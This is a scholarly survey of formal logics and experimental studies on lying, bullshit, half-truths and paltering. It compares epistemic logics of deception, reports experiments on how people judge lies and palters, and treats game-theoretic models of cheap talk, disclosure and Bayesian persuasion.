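Another group of logicians leaves out intention because it studies a different question, namely what the hearer believes after an announcement. Van Ditmarsch's *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) classifies announcements by the speaker's belief alone. An announcement of φ is truthful if the speaker believes φ, lying if he believes ¬φ, and bluffing if he believes neither. In the notation of van Ditmarsch and colleagues, [!φ]ψ means that ψ is true after a truthful announcement of φ, and [¡φ]ψ means that ψ is true after a lying one.

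Suppose Brendan knows that there is no dog in the yard but tells Zoe that there is. She assumes he is being truthful, so she rules out every situation in which he doesn't believe there is a dog. If she also thinks he would know whether there is one, only situations with a dog remain. An honest but mistaken Brendan would have changed her beliefs in the same way. His reasons for speaking affect her conclusion only through what she believes they are.

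The calculation goes wrong if Zoe already believes that there is no dog. She would then rule out every situation she considers possible, and an agent with no situations left believes everything, including contradictions. Van Ditmarsch therefore adapts the logic so that hearers do not accept statements they already believe to be false. Models that rank situations by plausibility also avoid the problem, because they allow her to change her mind.

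The two approaches can differ on whether a particular lie is possible. Suppose Brendan tells Zoe, "There is a dog outside, and you don't believe there is." Zoe cannot believe the whole sentence, because believing the first half would make the second half false. Treated as an announcement, the sentence is a lie if Brendan believes there is no dog, and the logic can show how it leads Zoe to believe there is one. In BIC, he cannot lie that the whole sentence is true, because he would have to intend Zoe to have a belief that no agent can have. He can still lie that there is a dog, which is presumably his aim.

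A classification based only on the speaker's belief is enough for a hearer deciding whether to rely on what she is told. Sakama and colleagues describe a definition by Liau, in which one agent trusts another about ψ if she believes that he would say ψ only if he believed it, and that he would believe it only if it were true. A joker fails the first condition just as a liar does. The hearer shouldn't act on his words in either case, though she may well want to know whether he is joking or lying before she gets angry with him.

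### Lies that nobody is meant to believe

The intention clause excludes jokes and fiction, which seems right. The main objection is that it also excludes some real lies. In *What does it take to tell a lie?*, Viebahn gives two examples from Carson. In one, Bill has seen Bob commit a murder. The investigator knows this from clear video evidence, and Bill knows that she knows, but a conviction requires an eyewitness. Bob has threatened to kill Bill if he talks, so Bill says, "I didn't see any murder." In the other, a dean has conclusive evidence that a student cheated. She punishes only students who confess, because she fears lawsuits, and the student knows this. He says that he did not cheat.

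Most philosophers in the debate think that Bill and the student are lying. Carson and Sorensen use such *bald-faced lies* to argue that lying does not require an intention to deceive. Bill wants to stay alive, and he does not expect the investigator to believe him. According to one argument, he also cannot rationally intend to deceive the investigator, because he thinks that is impossible.

BIC does not contain this last principle. Its axioms allow an agent to intend that the hearer believe σ while being certain that she never will, so a modeller could make Bill a liar by giving him such an intention. But Bill as Carson describes him has no such intention, so he does not satisfy either formula for lying. He would satisfy them if the intention clause were deleted.

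Defenders of the clause have two replies. Ishani Maitra argues that lying requires a real assertion, and the student is only acting as if he were making one. Viebahn answers that it makes sense to ask the student "Are you sure you didn't cheat?", which would be out of place if he were only pretending. This is some evidence that the assertion is real, although Maitra could say that a dean who asks the question is joining in the pretence. Jennifer Lackey accepts that the student makes an assertion but argues that he is being deceptive, because he conceals evidence needed to punish him. This stretches the usual notion of deception, because the dean already knows that he cheated and he is only withholding a confession.

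Neither reply works well for a case by Krstić. A murderer called Tony is hiding in Pinocchio's house when the police knock. Pinocchio wants to give Tony away without him noticing. The police know that Pinocchio's nose grows whenever he is about to lie, and he knows that they know it, but Tony doesn't know about the nose. Pinocchio says that Tony definitely isn't in the house. This looks like a real assertion, and its purpose is to make the police believe the truth, which his growing nose reveals. Krstić (2021) distinguishes it from the usual bald-faced lie, in which the speaker thinks everyone already knows the statement is false.

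BIC's lie with an objective cannot describe this case either. If σ is "Tony is not here" and φ is "Tony is here", the clause B_a B_b (σ ⊃ φ) means that Pinocchio thinks the police already believe φ, but another clause requires him not to think so. The police infer φ from his nose, and the formula only allows an inference from what he says.

If a definition of lying doesn't require an intention to deceive, it needs another way to exclude jokes. Most philosophers who drop that requirement use a more demanding notion of assertion. On Stokke's definition, a liar says something she believes to be false and proposes to add it to the *common ground*, meaning what the participants in a conversation take as accepted. Viebahn's definition instead requires her to *commit* herself to it. A joker does neither, while Bill arguably does both. Viebahn's definition still requires the speaker to intend to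 communicate the content, but not to intend that the hearer believe it.

### What ordinary speakers count as a lie

Philosophers mostly agree that a definition of lying should fit ordinary usage where it can, so several have run experiments. Some concern the requirement that the speaker *believe* the statement false. In a 1981 study by Coleman and Kay, a girl who wants to miss an arithmetic test tells her mother she is sick, and then turns out to have measles. A large majority of participants said she had lied.

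Turri and Turri (2015) found the same for a similar story, with more than 80 per cent of participants calling the statement a lie. But when offered a choice between "He tried to lie and actually did lie" and "He tried to lie but only thinks he lied", 90 per cent chose the second. Wiegmann and colleagues suspected that participants were choosing that answer to report that the statement was true. When they added this fact to both options, a clear majority said that he had actually lied. As Viebahn concludes, the evidence favours a definition based on the speaker's belief.

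The evidence about intention is harder to interpret. Arico and Fallis (2013) presented participants with six bald-faced lies, and virtually all of them judged that the speakers were lying. This supports Carson only if participants also thought that the speakers did not intend to deceive, which Arico and Fallis did not ask. Meibauer (2016) did ask, and participants said that the speakers intended to deceive.

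Rutschmann and Wiegmann (2017), in *No need for an intention to deceive?*, therefore compared bald-faced lies with a new kind, the *indifferent* lie, in which the speaker says something she believes to be false and does not care whether the hearer believes it. In two experiments, each participant read one of five scenarios and judged whether it contained a lie, whether the speaker intended to deceive anyone, and how moral the behaviour was. Participants classed all the bald-faced statements as lies but, like Meibauer's participants, widely attributed an intention to deceive to the speakers. They classed the indifferent statements as lies too, but judged that the speakers did not intend to deceive. They also thought lying was wrong whether or not the speaker intended to deceive.

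Krstić replied that the indifferent speaker does deceive intentionally, so her lie is not a counterexample. Wiegmann and Rutschmann (2020) agreed that she deceives intentionally but argued that this is different from intending to deceive. They gave 268 participants a new example of an indifferent lie and asked about each separately. Most thought that the speaker had deceived the hearer intentionally but had not intended to deceive. This resembles the difference between indirect and direct intent. Many people would say that Bob destroyed Alice's car intentionally, although he did not set out to. Asking participants only whether someone deceived "intentionally" may therefore reveal what the speaker knowingly did rather than what she was aiming at.

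Pinocchio's case avoids this problem, because he expects the police to end up with a true belief. When Krstić and Wiegmann tested the case in 2022, clear majorities judged that he lied and that he did not intend to deceive the police. This is the best evidence so far that the ordinary concept of lying does not require an intention to deceive, though people may judge everyday cases differently from a story about a magic nose.

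Intent still affects what people call a lie. Weissman and Terkourafi (2019) wrote fifteen stories in which a speaker implies something false without stating it. Participants rated the stories on a seven-point scale and judged the speaker to be lying in only two. Wiegmann later reran the study with one change: he told participants outright that the speaker wanted the hearer to believe the false implication. Ratings rose for all fifteen stories, and nine were now clearly on the "lie" side of the scale. In three more recent experiments, speakers gave explanations they knew to be false, and participants more often called these lies when the speaker gave them in order to deceive.

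These results are easier to reconcile if intent is a strong sign of lying but not a necessary condition. When a speaker implies something, her intention helps show what she was putting forward. Bill's flat denial leaves no doubt about what he was putting forward. A logic with only yes-or-no conditions cannot represent a feature that makes an act more clearly a lie, so both the full formula and the shortened one will misclassify some cases.

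### The cost of an intention operator

Keeping the clause also creates a technical problem. BIC models intention in the standard way, using possible situations, and any logical truth holds in every situation an agent might intend. As a result, every agent intends every logical truth. Sakama and colleagues need this rule to prove that their axioms are complete, but they acknowledge that the semantics makes their agents unrealistic. Zoe, for example, intends that it either will or will not rain tomorrow. Nobody acts to bring that about, so the intention operator does not quite match the ordinary notion of intention.

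Communication follows the same rule, with stranger results. BIC has a theorem that everyone always communicates every logical truth to everyone else, sincerely and with the intention of being believed, so nobody can withhold one. Suppose someone writes a logic puzzle and keeps the solution to herself. The solution is that if the clues are true, the gardener did it. That sentence is a logical truth, so in BIC she has already communicated it to every reader, and every reader already believes it.

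Intentions also extend to logical consequences. If Brendan intends Zoe to believe that there is a dog outside, he also intends her to believe that there is a dog or a cow outside. If he thinks there is neither, he has told her two lies with one sentence, which is odd but harmless.

Foreseen side effects could cause more trouble. BIC has no rule that agents intend everything they believe will follow from what they intend, so Bob can intend to burn down his garage without intending to destroy Alice's car. As with Leturc and Bonnet's operator, this works only if the modeller includes a situation in which one result occurs without the other.

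## Truthful telling as a special case

The nurse and the rival both give the patient a true diagnosis, and he believes it. In the 2021 logic, each has persuaded him, since persuading means knowingly bringing about a belief. Bonnet and colleagues see no need for a further category, because they assume nothing about the persuader's intention. They write that truthful telling "is simply captured by persuasion". They add that this also covers people who deceive by telling the truth, since a persuader can have a malevolent intention.

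The first claim is correct but limited. Anyone who knowingly gets a hearer to believe something satisfies the formula for persuasion, whether the belief is true or false. The second claim is more doubtful, because wishing someone harm and deceiving them are different things.

### Three options

One option is to follow Bonnet and colleagues and give truthful telling no formula of its own. Another is to mark it by what the speaker believes:

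TruthfullyTells(i, j, φ) = Persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ B_i Xφ

This is their formula for deception with φ in place of ¬φ. A third option adds a clause about what the speaker is trying to achieve, as in BIC's definition of intentionally sincere speech. The 2021 logic would need an intention operator to express this clause.

The second option makes truthfulness depend on the speaker's belief, not on the facts. *A Causal Theory of Speech Acts* calls an utterance *trustful* if it is true and *truthful* if the speaker believes it. The guide who mistakenly sends the traveller the wrong way is truthful but not trustful. The reverse holds for a liar who says something true by accident.

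### Why there are exactly three kinds

Classifying by belief has the advantage that it leaves nothing out. Sakama and colleagues proved this for intentional communication in BIC. Whenever a communicates σ to b and intends b to believe it, she is speaking sincerely, lying or bullshitting:

C_ab σ ∧ I_a B_b σ ≡ I-SIN_ab(σ) ∨ LIE_ab(σ) ∨ I-BS_ab(σ)

Here I-SIN stands for intentionally sincere speech and I-BS for intentional bullshit. The proof takes four steps.

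1. Either a believes σ or she does not. If she does, then she communicates σ, believes it and intends b to believe it, which is the definition of intentionally sincere speech.
2. If she does not believe σ, then either she believes ¬σ or she does not. If she does, she is lying.
3. If she believes neither σ nor ¬σ, she meets the definition of intentional bullshit.
4. In the other direction, all three definitions include both C_ab σ and I_a B_b σ, so each of them implies the left-hand side.

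The three kinds cannot overlap either. Agents in BIC never believe a contradiction, so no agent believes both σ and ¬σ, and an agent who bullshits believes neither.

The intention clause appears throughout this proof, but no step depends on it. If we delete it, the same steps show that all communication divides into sincere speech, statements the speaker believes to be false (including jokes) and bullshit. The only assumption required is that the speaker's beliefs are consistent.

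It should therefore carry over to the 2021 logic, where every agent finds at least one situation plausible and so cannot believe a contradiction. Each situation also has exactly one next moment, so "φ will be false" and "it is not the case that φ will be true" are equivalent. Persuading someone of φ then divides into three kinds, depending on whether the persuader believes φ will be true, believes it will be false, or believes neither.

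### Smooth-talking

The definitions that Bonnet and colleagues actually give do not divide persuasion in this way. Their third kind is smooth-talking:

SmoothTalks(i, j, φ) = Persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ ¬K^post_i X¬φ ∧ ¬K^post_i ¬X¬φ

The persuader does not know, given what she has chosen to do, whether φ will be false. Their example is a journalist who spreads the story that Obama was a Muslim with no idea whether he was. They describe the formula as equivalent to bullshit in BIC. They say they used knowledge to capture complete uncertainty, where the persuader believes neither φ nor its negation.

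Using knowledge has the opposite effect. People often believe things they do not know, so lacking knowledge is a weaker condition than lacking belief, and more persuaders meet it. For example, suppose a bridge is either safe or dangerous, and Michael either tells Gertrude that it is safe or keeps quiet. Neither has information that rules out any of the four combinations of the bridge's state and Michael's choice. Michael finds only the combinations with a dangerous bridge plausible, and Gertrude trusts him to call the bridge safe only if it is.

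| Situation | Plausible to Michael? | Plausible to Gertrude? | Does Gertrude then believe the bridge is safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, he speaks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safe, he keeps quiet | No | Yes | No |
| Dangerous, he speaks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dangerous, he keeps quiet | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose the third row is the real situation. Michael persuades Gertrude, because he knows that speaking will convince her and that silence would not. He deceives her, because the bridge is dangerous in every situation he finds plausible. But he also smooth-talks her, because he does not know whether the bridge is safe. He cannot rule out the first row, where it is safe, or the third, where it is dangerous.

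If Michael finds only the safe situations plausible, he is being honest with Gertrude, but he still counts as smooth-talking her, because the formula does not depend on which situations he finds plausible. The same can happen to the guide, who is sure that the station is to the left when it isn't. She knows neither that it is to the left nor that it isn't, so if she persuades the traveller, she is in the same category as the journalist. In BIC, by contrast, she is intentionally sincere.

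The obvious correction is to replace knowledge with belief:

SmoothTalks(i, j, φ) = Persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ ¬B_i Xφ ∧ ¬B_i X¬φ

Reckless deception needs the same correction. Bonnet and colleagues define it by what the deceiver does not *know* about the effect on the hearer, but they define malevolent deception by what she *believes* about that effect. A charlatan who believes, without knowing, that his cure will leave the customer worse off therefore counts as both malevolent and reckless.

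B_i raises a less obvious problem, because in the 2021 logic an agent's beliefs do not take account of the action she is choosing. Suppose a poisoner stirs arsenic into a wary guest's tea while assuring him that it is safe to drink. He sees her do it but thinks the powder is sugar. Before she chose, she found it plausible that she would leave the tea alone, so "the tea will be poisoned" is not true in every situation she finds plausible, and she does not meet the belief condition for deception. Under the original definitions she is not smooth-talking either, because given her choice she knows that the tea will be poisoned. The corrected definition is no better here, because it would count her as a smooth-talker.

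We can fix this by considering only the plausible situations in which she does what she is actually doing. As long as at least one exists, her beliefs are still consistent and the three-way division holds. This changes nothing when the speaker's action does not affect whether φ is true, as in the bridge example.

### Telling the truth to hurt

The rival's case shows why a malevolent intention is not enough for deception. The diagnosis is correct, and both the rival and the patient believe it. The patient acquires no false belief unless he also concludes that the rival is a friend. The rival has behaved badly, but a definition of deception should not cover what he did.

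Can the 2021 logic represent what is wrong with his behaviour in some other way? One possibility is to take the clause about the hearer's bad future from malevolent deception and attach it to truthful telling:

TruthfullyTells(i, j, φ) ∧ B_i X(B_j φ → bad_j)

This separates the rival from the nurse if they expect different things. The nurse thinks the patient will recover once he understands his illness, and the rival might think the news will ruin the patient's life. But the rival might instead agree with her about the treatment and enjoy the patient's shock. Their expectations then match, and the formula treats them alike. It also covers a doctor who regretfully gives a hopeless diagnosis because her patient asked for the truth.

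BIC has an intention operator, but its definition of intentionally sincere speech does not separate the nurse from the rival either, because both intend the patient to believe the diagnosis. They differ in what they want that belief to lead to. Sakama and colleagues define versions of lying, bullshitting, withholding and half-truth with a further objective, but no such version of sincere speech. One built on the same pattern would not quite work, because their objectives are always things the speaker wants the hearer to *believe*, whereas the rival wants the patient to suffer. The clause we need is I_a h, where h stands for "the patient suffers".

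This clause is not specific to truthful telling. Someone who invents a frightening diagnosis out of spite also satisfies it, and so might someone who makes one up without knowing whether it is right. The rival's malice may be worth representing in a formal theory, but malice can accompany truth, lies or bullshit, so it makes more sense to define it once for all three than to build it into a special kind of truthful telling.

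### Telling the truth to mislead

The car seller's case is the reverse of the rival's, because the seller may wish the buyer well but says something true that leads the buyer to a false conclusion. His statement, σ, is "it has never broken down for me", and the buyer's conclusion, δ, is "he has owned the car for years". In the 2021 logic, a seller who foresees this inference deceives the buyer about δ.

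But σ does not occur in the formula Deceives(seller, buyer, δ). The formula would also be true if the seller had lied about how long he had owned the car, or had left a worn road atlas with his name in it on the back seat. So it can express the buyer's complaint that he was deceived, but not the seller's defence that every word was true.

The 2014 logic can express both. Sakama and colleagues define a half-truth on σ to reach δ as follows:

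HT_ab(σ, δ) = I-SIN_ab(σ) ∧ ¬B_a B_b δ ∧ B_a B_b(σ ⊃ δ) ∧ B_a ¬δ ∧ ¬C_ab ¬δ ∧ I_a B_b δ

The speaker is intentionally sincere about σ. As in a lie with an objective, she does not think the hearer believes δ yet, but she expects him to infer it from σ. She believes δ is false, does not tell him so, and intends him to believe δ. In the paper's example, a man who wants to marry his girlfriend Mary tells her that he has a permanent position. He expects her to conclude that he will have a stable income, but he doesn't mention that the company is nearly bankrupt.

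A half-truth can also have a further objective, such as getting the listener to believe something that the speaker need not think is false. The car seller may have no idea whether his car is reliable, but he tells a half-truth about how long he has owned it so that the buyer will think it is. For the man with the new job, the further objective is to get Mary to agree to marry him.

The teacher satisfies every part of the definition except the last, I_a B_b δ. She believes her lesson and wants the class to believe it, she expects one pupil to overgeneralise, and she does not correct him in advance, but she does not intend his mistake. If we delete that last clause, her lesson counts as a half-truth. So does the answer of a seller who sees what the buyer will conclude but is only trying to answer a question. The intention clause therefore matters more here than in the three-way division, where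 we could remove it without affecting the proof.

The formula has a defect unrelated to intention. Sakama and colleagues state that two half-truths leading to the same conclusion do not always combine into one, because a hearer might draw the conclusion from either statement alone but not from both together. This is true of hearers, but the formula implies the opposite. Anyone who accepts "if σ, then δ", read as ⊃, must also accept "if σ and λ, then δ" for any λ, and the formula's other clauses also combine. Suppose the man also tells Mary, truthfully, that the company lost its largest customer last week. If mentioning the job was a half-truth, then so is mentioning both facts, and it leads to the same conclusion. The usual remedy for a half-truth is to tell more of the truth, but in BIC this works only if the addition logically implies that δ is false. Fixing this would require a conditional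 that allows exceptions.

The 2021 logic could have a formula for truthful deception too. Its language includes names for actions, so the modeller can include an action "say σ" and write:

choose(i says σ) ∧ B_i σ ∧ Deceives(i, j, δ)

The action names are only labels, so the modeller would also have to specify which sentence goes with each action. But this formula expresses, without mentioning intention, that the speaker deceived the hearer about δ by saying something she believed. Like Deceives, it would cover both the teacher and the car seller.

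### Goals and ulterior motives

Before either logic existed, Vincent and Castelfranchi (1981), in *On the art of deception*, discussed how to lie while saying the truth. They analysed examples of lying and deceiving in terms of goals and proposed a taxonomy of such acts. In this kind of analysis, the speaker's purpose is part of the act, so two people who say the same thing with the same beliefs may have performed different acts.

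Some formal definitions cover indirect lies. In one that Sakama and colleagues attribute to Pan and co-workers, the speaker regards her utterance as sincere but intends the hearer to come to believe something that she does not believe. This requires less than BIC's half-truth, where she must believe that the conclusion is *false*. A car seller with no opinion about the car's reliability would be telling an indirect lie about its reliability, and we would not need to consider how long he had owned it.

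According to Sakama and colleagues, Isaac and Bridewell consider a hearer who believes something and then hears a speaker deny it. Before deciding what to do, the hearer tries to work out whether the speaker has an ulterior motive. Isaac and Bridewell distinguish lying, bullshit, paltering and pandering. Paltering, as they use the term, is close to BIC's half-truth. Pandering resembles bullshit in that the speaker does not care whether what he says is true, but he may happen to know that it is.

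Pandering does not fit into a classification by belief. Suppose a politician tells a crowd of farmers that farming is the backbone of the country. He believes it, but would have said it even if he didn't. BIC classifies him as sincere, and the statement is honest because he believes it. But a farmer deciding whether to rely on his next remark would do better to consider his motive and classify him as a panderer, since he will again say whatever the crowd wants to hear.

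Another way of deceiving with the truth falls outside BIC altogether. Prodan and Visu-Petra point out in *The Art of Telling the Truth to Deceive* that in competitive situations the hearer may expect to be deceived, and a false statement may then fail to deceive him. The truth can work better if he takes it for a lie. A card player with a strong hand might say so, hoping her opponent will think she is bluffing.

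The card player believes what she says, so she is neither lying nor bullshitting. She isn't telling a half-truth, because that would require her to intend her opponent to believe her, and she isn't withholding the information, because she has just announced it. The theorem about the three kinds of intentional communication does not apply to her, since she does not want him to believe her statement. The only BIC category left is sincere speech. In the 2021 logic she deceives him, provided she knows he will disbelieve her, because the formula depends only on the belief she produces in him and her own belief about the same matter. Leaving out what she says is an advantage in this case.

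### Experiments on paltering

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering, or misleading people with true statements, in negotiation. In the first pilot, 100 people read definitions of paltering, lying and failing to correct a mistake, then classified nine examples. They classified 7.9 correctly on average and found paltering no harder to recognise than the other two.

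People are also more willing to palter than to lie. In one experiment, 550 participants imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked by email whether it had ever had problems. Half the participants chose between admitting the faults and lying that there had never been any. The other half chose between admitting the faults and paltering, by saying truthfully that the car drove smoothly and had started the week before in freezing weather. Admitting the faults gave a 30 per cent chance of a one-dollar bonus, the palter 60 per cent and the lie 80 per cent. Although the palter was less likely to earn the bonus than the lie, 71 per cent of those offered the palter chose it, compared with 55 per cent of those offered the lie. Participants also rated the palter as more ethical, at 4.05 on a seven-point scale against 2.12 for the lie.

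Paltering worked about as well as lying in a face-to-face experiment with 80 students. Each played the owner of land that would be worth much more if the buyer planned to develop it commercially. The buyer, who was working with the researchers, always planned to. When the seller asked about this, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by saying that the firm had only ever developed residential property.

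| Buyer's answer | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Lowest price sellers would accept, on average | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.32 |

The differences between paltering and lying in this table are not statistically significant. In a further experiment, 155 people read about a similar negotiation. Once they knew the truth, they also judged a palter about as unethical as a lie and trusted the palterer about as little as the liar.

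People who palter, or mislead with true statements, judge themselves less harshly than the people they mislead do. When 98 pairs negotiated over a property online, Rogers and colleagues told some buyers to palter and others to answer accurately. Those told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7 on average, while their sellers, after learning what the buyers had known, rated it at 2.8. Buyers told to palter gained an extra $1.6 million when they reached a deal, but 15 per cent of these pairs failed to agree, compared with 2 per cent of the others. With the failed negotiations included, the two groups of buyers earned about the same. A fifth of the buyers told to answer accurately paltered anyway.

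The answer suggested to the paltering buyers was "As you know, we have only ever done residential development". This is a typical palter, but it does not count as a half-truth in BIC. The phrase "as you know" suggests that the seller already believes the statement. If the buyer thinks she does, and also thinks she accepts that a firm with this history will build houses again, then he must think she has already concluded that it will. But the definition of half-truth requires him not to think so. The seller's inference starts from the buyer's choice of this reply to her question. We could represent that by replacing σ ⊃ δ with C_ab σ ⊃ δ, so that the conclusion follows from his saying σ. BIC would also need to distinguish what she believed before he spoke from what she believes afterwards.

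In the last experiment, 255 people imagined paltering about a car's engine. They rated themselves as less ethical if the buyer had asked whether the engine had problems (2.74 out of 7) than if the buyer had only mentioned assuming that it did (3.41). They also felt more obliged to say something about the engine when asked, which partly explained the difference. Neither logic can represent a question or the obligation to answer it.

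A second pilot study asked 184 executives on a negotiation course about their own habits. About half (52 per cent) said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21 per cent said they lied as often. These figures should be treated with some caution because others have alleged that some papers on different subjects by Francesca Gino, one of the five authors, contained fabricated data. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, part of a project in which Gino's co-authors report who collected the data, three of her four co-authors stated that she had been involved in collecting the data for this pilot but not for any of the other studies. The fourth did not know. The experiments described above do not depend on this pilot.

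Sakama and colleagues rank half-truth as the mildest of their four kinds of dishonesty. They advise agents never to lie, bullshit or withhold information if a half-truth will do, and suggest that an agent caught telling a half-truth can perhaps still be trusted not to lie. The ranking matches how palterers see themselves, but the people they misled did not trust them much more than they trusted liars. Ranking half-truth as milder than withholding is also odd, since the same paper proves that every half-truth on σ to reach δ involves withholding ¬δ.

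In *Truthfully Misleading*, Reboul gives a reason to expect a difference. The more strongly a speaker commits herself to a claim, the more persuasive she is, but the more her reputation suffers if the hearer discovers the deception. Someone who only implies a falsehood has committed herself less, so her reputation should suffer less. The honesty ratings in the face-to-face experiment do point in this direction, at 2.98 for palterers and 2.32 for liars. With only 80 participants in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

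### Is a separate category worth having?

If deception deserves its own name, truthful telling seems to deserve one too, especially when designing agents that are supposed to get people to believe what the agents think true and not what they think false. The simplest objection is that the category adds nothing, because anyone who needs it can write Persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ B_i Xφ. This is true, but it applies equally to deception, which Bonnet and colleagues define by adding one clause to persuasion.

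A more serious worry is that the label would make some deceivers look honest. The car seller truthfully tells the buyer that the car has never broken down for him, and he could cite the definition in his defence. But all these categories are relative to a particular sentence, so he can truthfully tell the buyer σ while deceiving him about δ. Whether he has been honest depends on everything he knowingly led the buyer to believe, not just on what he said.

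A theory with a category for truthful telling may not need a separate one for *deceiving* by telling the truth if its only purpose is to measure the harm to the hearer. The sellers in the face-to-face experiment would have accepted several million dollars less after a palter than after the truth, much as they would have after a lie. But anyone trying to detect deception needs to distinguish palters from lies, because checking a speaker's statements against the facts will expose a liar and miss a palterer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists whether lying is morally worse than deceiving among the central questions of the field, and that question cannot be expressed in a logic that leaves out the speaker's words.

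The case for including intent is strongest for half-truths. The car seller and the teacher both say something they believe and foresee a false conclusion, so only the intention clause distinguishes them. It is less clear whether a definition needs to distinguish them. In the pilot studies, Rogers and colleagues defined paltering as saying true things that "knowingly lead" someone to a false conclusion, which fits the teacher too. However, all their examples involved people who stood to gain from the mistake. They did not test whether hearers would be as angry with a speaker who foresaw the mistake but had nothing to gain from it.

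## Preferences in place of intent in game theory

The car seller profits from the buyer's mistake, while the teacher gains nothing from her pupil's. Economists can represent this difference without mentioning intention, by giving each person a *payoff function*, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. In a sender-receiver game, the sender knows the state of the world and chooses a message. The receiver sees only the message and chooses an action.

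Economists predict what the players will do by looking for an *equilibrium*. In each state, the sender's message must be a *best response*, meaning that no other message would give her a higher payoff, given how the receiver reacts to each one. The receiver must choose the best action for himself given his beliefs, which he must form by the rules of probability, knowing the sender's strategy. A sender who would benefit from a false belief will therefore try to produce one, but the receiver expects this and allows for it.

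### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) examines how much a sender can communicate when her interests only partly match the receiver's. Economists call the messages in this model "cheap talk" because sending them does not directly affect either player's payoff. The sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in.

Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) illustrate the model with a manager who knows how much her firm should invest, m, and shareholders who choose the investment, y. All values of m between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The shareholders want y to equal m, but the manager wants to run a bigger firm and would like a little more:

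Shareholders' payoff: −(y − m)²

Manager's payoff: −(y − (m + b))²

Suppose the bias b is 0.1. The manager cannot credibly report the exact value of m, because if the shareholders believed her, she would overstate it by 0.1. A vaguer report can be credible, such as saying "low" when m is below some cutoff and "high" when it is above.

1. After "low", m is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to the cut, so the shareholders' best investment is cut/2. After "high", it is (1 + cut)/2.
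2. When m is exactly at the cut, the manager must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise she would also switch messages for values of m just to one side of it. Her ideal investment, cut + 0.1, must therefore lie midway between the two investments.
3. The midpoint is cut/2 + 1/4. Setting this equal to cut + 0.1 gives a cut of 0.3.

The shareholders invest 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A third message would not help, because the same indifference condition makes each interval 4b = 0.4 longer than the one before. Three intervals would have a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the whole range has length 1. A "babbling" equilibrium also always exists, in which the manager's words are uninformative and the shareholders ignore them.

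The manager's bias hurts her too. With two messages her average loss is about 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if the shareholders could see m themselves. She would gladly commit to telling the truth if she could.

The manager always tells the truth if "low" means "below 0.3" and "high" means "above 0.3". *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019; journal version 2020) shows that every equilibrium outcome in such games can arise from messages that are true but incomplete. It also shows that lies can produce the same outcomes. Suppose the manager says "above 0.3" whenever m is below 0.3, and "below 0.3" whenever m is above it. The shareholders understand the code and invest exactly as before, but every message is a lie. Since the payoffs are the same in both equilibria, we cannot use them to determine whether she is lying. For that we need a language whose meanings do not depend on the game.

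In this language, a lie sometimes serves the shareholders better than the truth. When m is 0.35, the manager truthfully says "high" and the shareholders invest 0.65, which is 0.3 too much. If she had lied and said "low", they would have invested 0.15, which is only 0.2 too little.

### Reports that cannot be false

Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, divides most theories of direct communication into cheap talk and *verifiable disclosure*, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives a standard model of disclosure. A salesman on commission has several pieces of data about his product. He may report them exactly, vaguely or not at all, but truth-in-advertising laws or product demonstrations rule out false reports. For instance, if a car does 40 miles to the gallon, he may say it does at least 20.

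Milgrom proved that the salesman nevertheless discloses everything relevant to the purchase. The salesman could always report his data exactly, so he will use a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as high an estimate of quality. The buyer's estimates are therefore never too low. Because the buyer knows the salesman's strategy, his estimates are also right on average, so they are never too high either. The buyer assumes that any information the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be, so the salesman gains nothing by withholding it.

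This salesman may want to mislead people as much as a successful cheat does, but he fails because the buyer can tell when something is missing. The job applicant who keeps quiet about his criminal record would fail in the same way if the employer knew that he could easily have proved a clean record if he had one. He would still be withholding information in the sense of BIC, but the employer would infer the criminal record from his silence.

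This result depends on a strong assumption. Milgrom points out that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." In a second version, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer then assumes that each unreported piece is no more favourable than the least favourable one he has heard. If the buyer isn't sure whether the salesman has any information, silence need not count against the salesman, and Sobel notes that partial disclosure may then be the only equilibrium.

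### The prosecutor and the judge

In the models so far, the sender already has her information and decides what to say about it. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the sender decides what information anyone will have. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she will convict if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to run, and must then report the full result honestly.

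If the prosecutor learns nothing, the judge always acquits. If he runs a perfect test, she convicts 30 per cent of defendants. His best choice is a test that flags every guilty defendant and each innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is guilty with probability exactly 0.5, so the judge convicts all 60. If the test flagged any more innocent people, the probability would drop below 0.5 and she would convict nobody.

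The judge knows exactly how the test works and why the prosecutor chose it, and she makes no mistake in her reasoning. Yet half the people she convicts are innocent. The test also doesn't make her verdicts more accurate, since she is right in 70 cases out of 100, as she would be if she acquitted everybody.

The prosecutor's wishes alone do not produce this result. If we keep the payoffs and change what he can do, the conviction rate changes completely:

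| What the prosecutor can do | Defendants convicted | Innocent people among them |
|---|---|---|
| Knows who is guilty and can say anything | 0% | None |
| Knows who is guilty and can prove it or keep quiet | 30% | None |
| Chooses the test and must report the result | 60% | Half |

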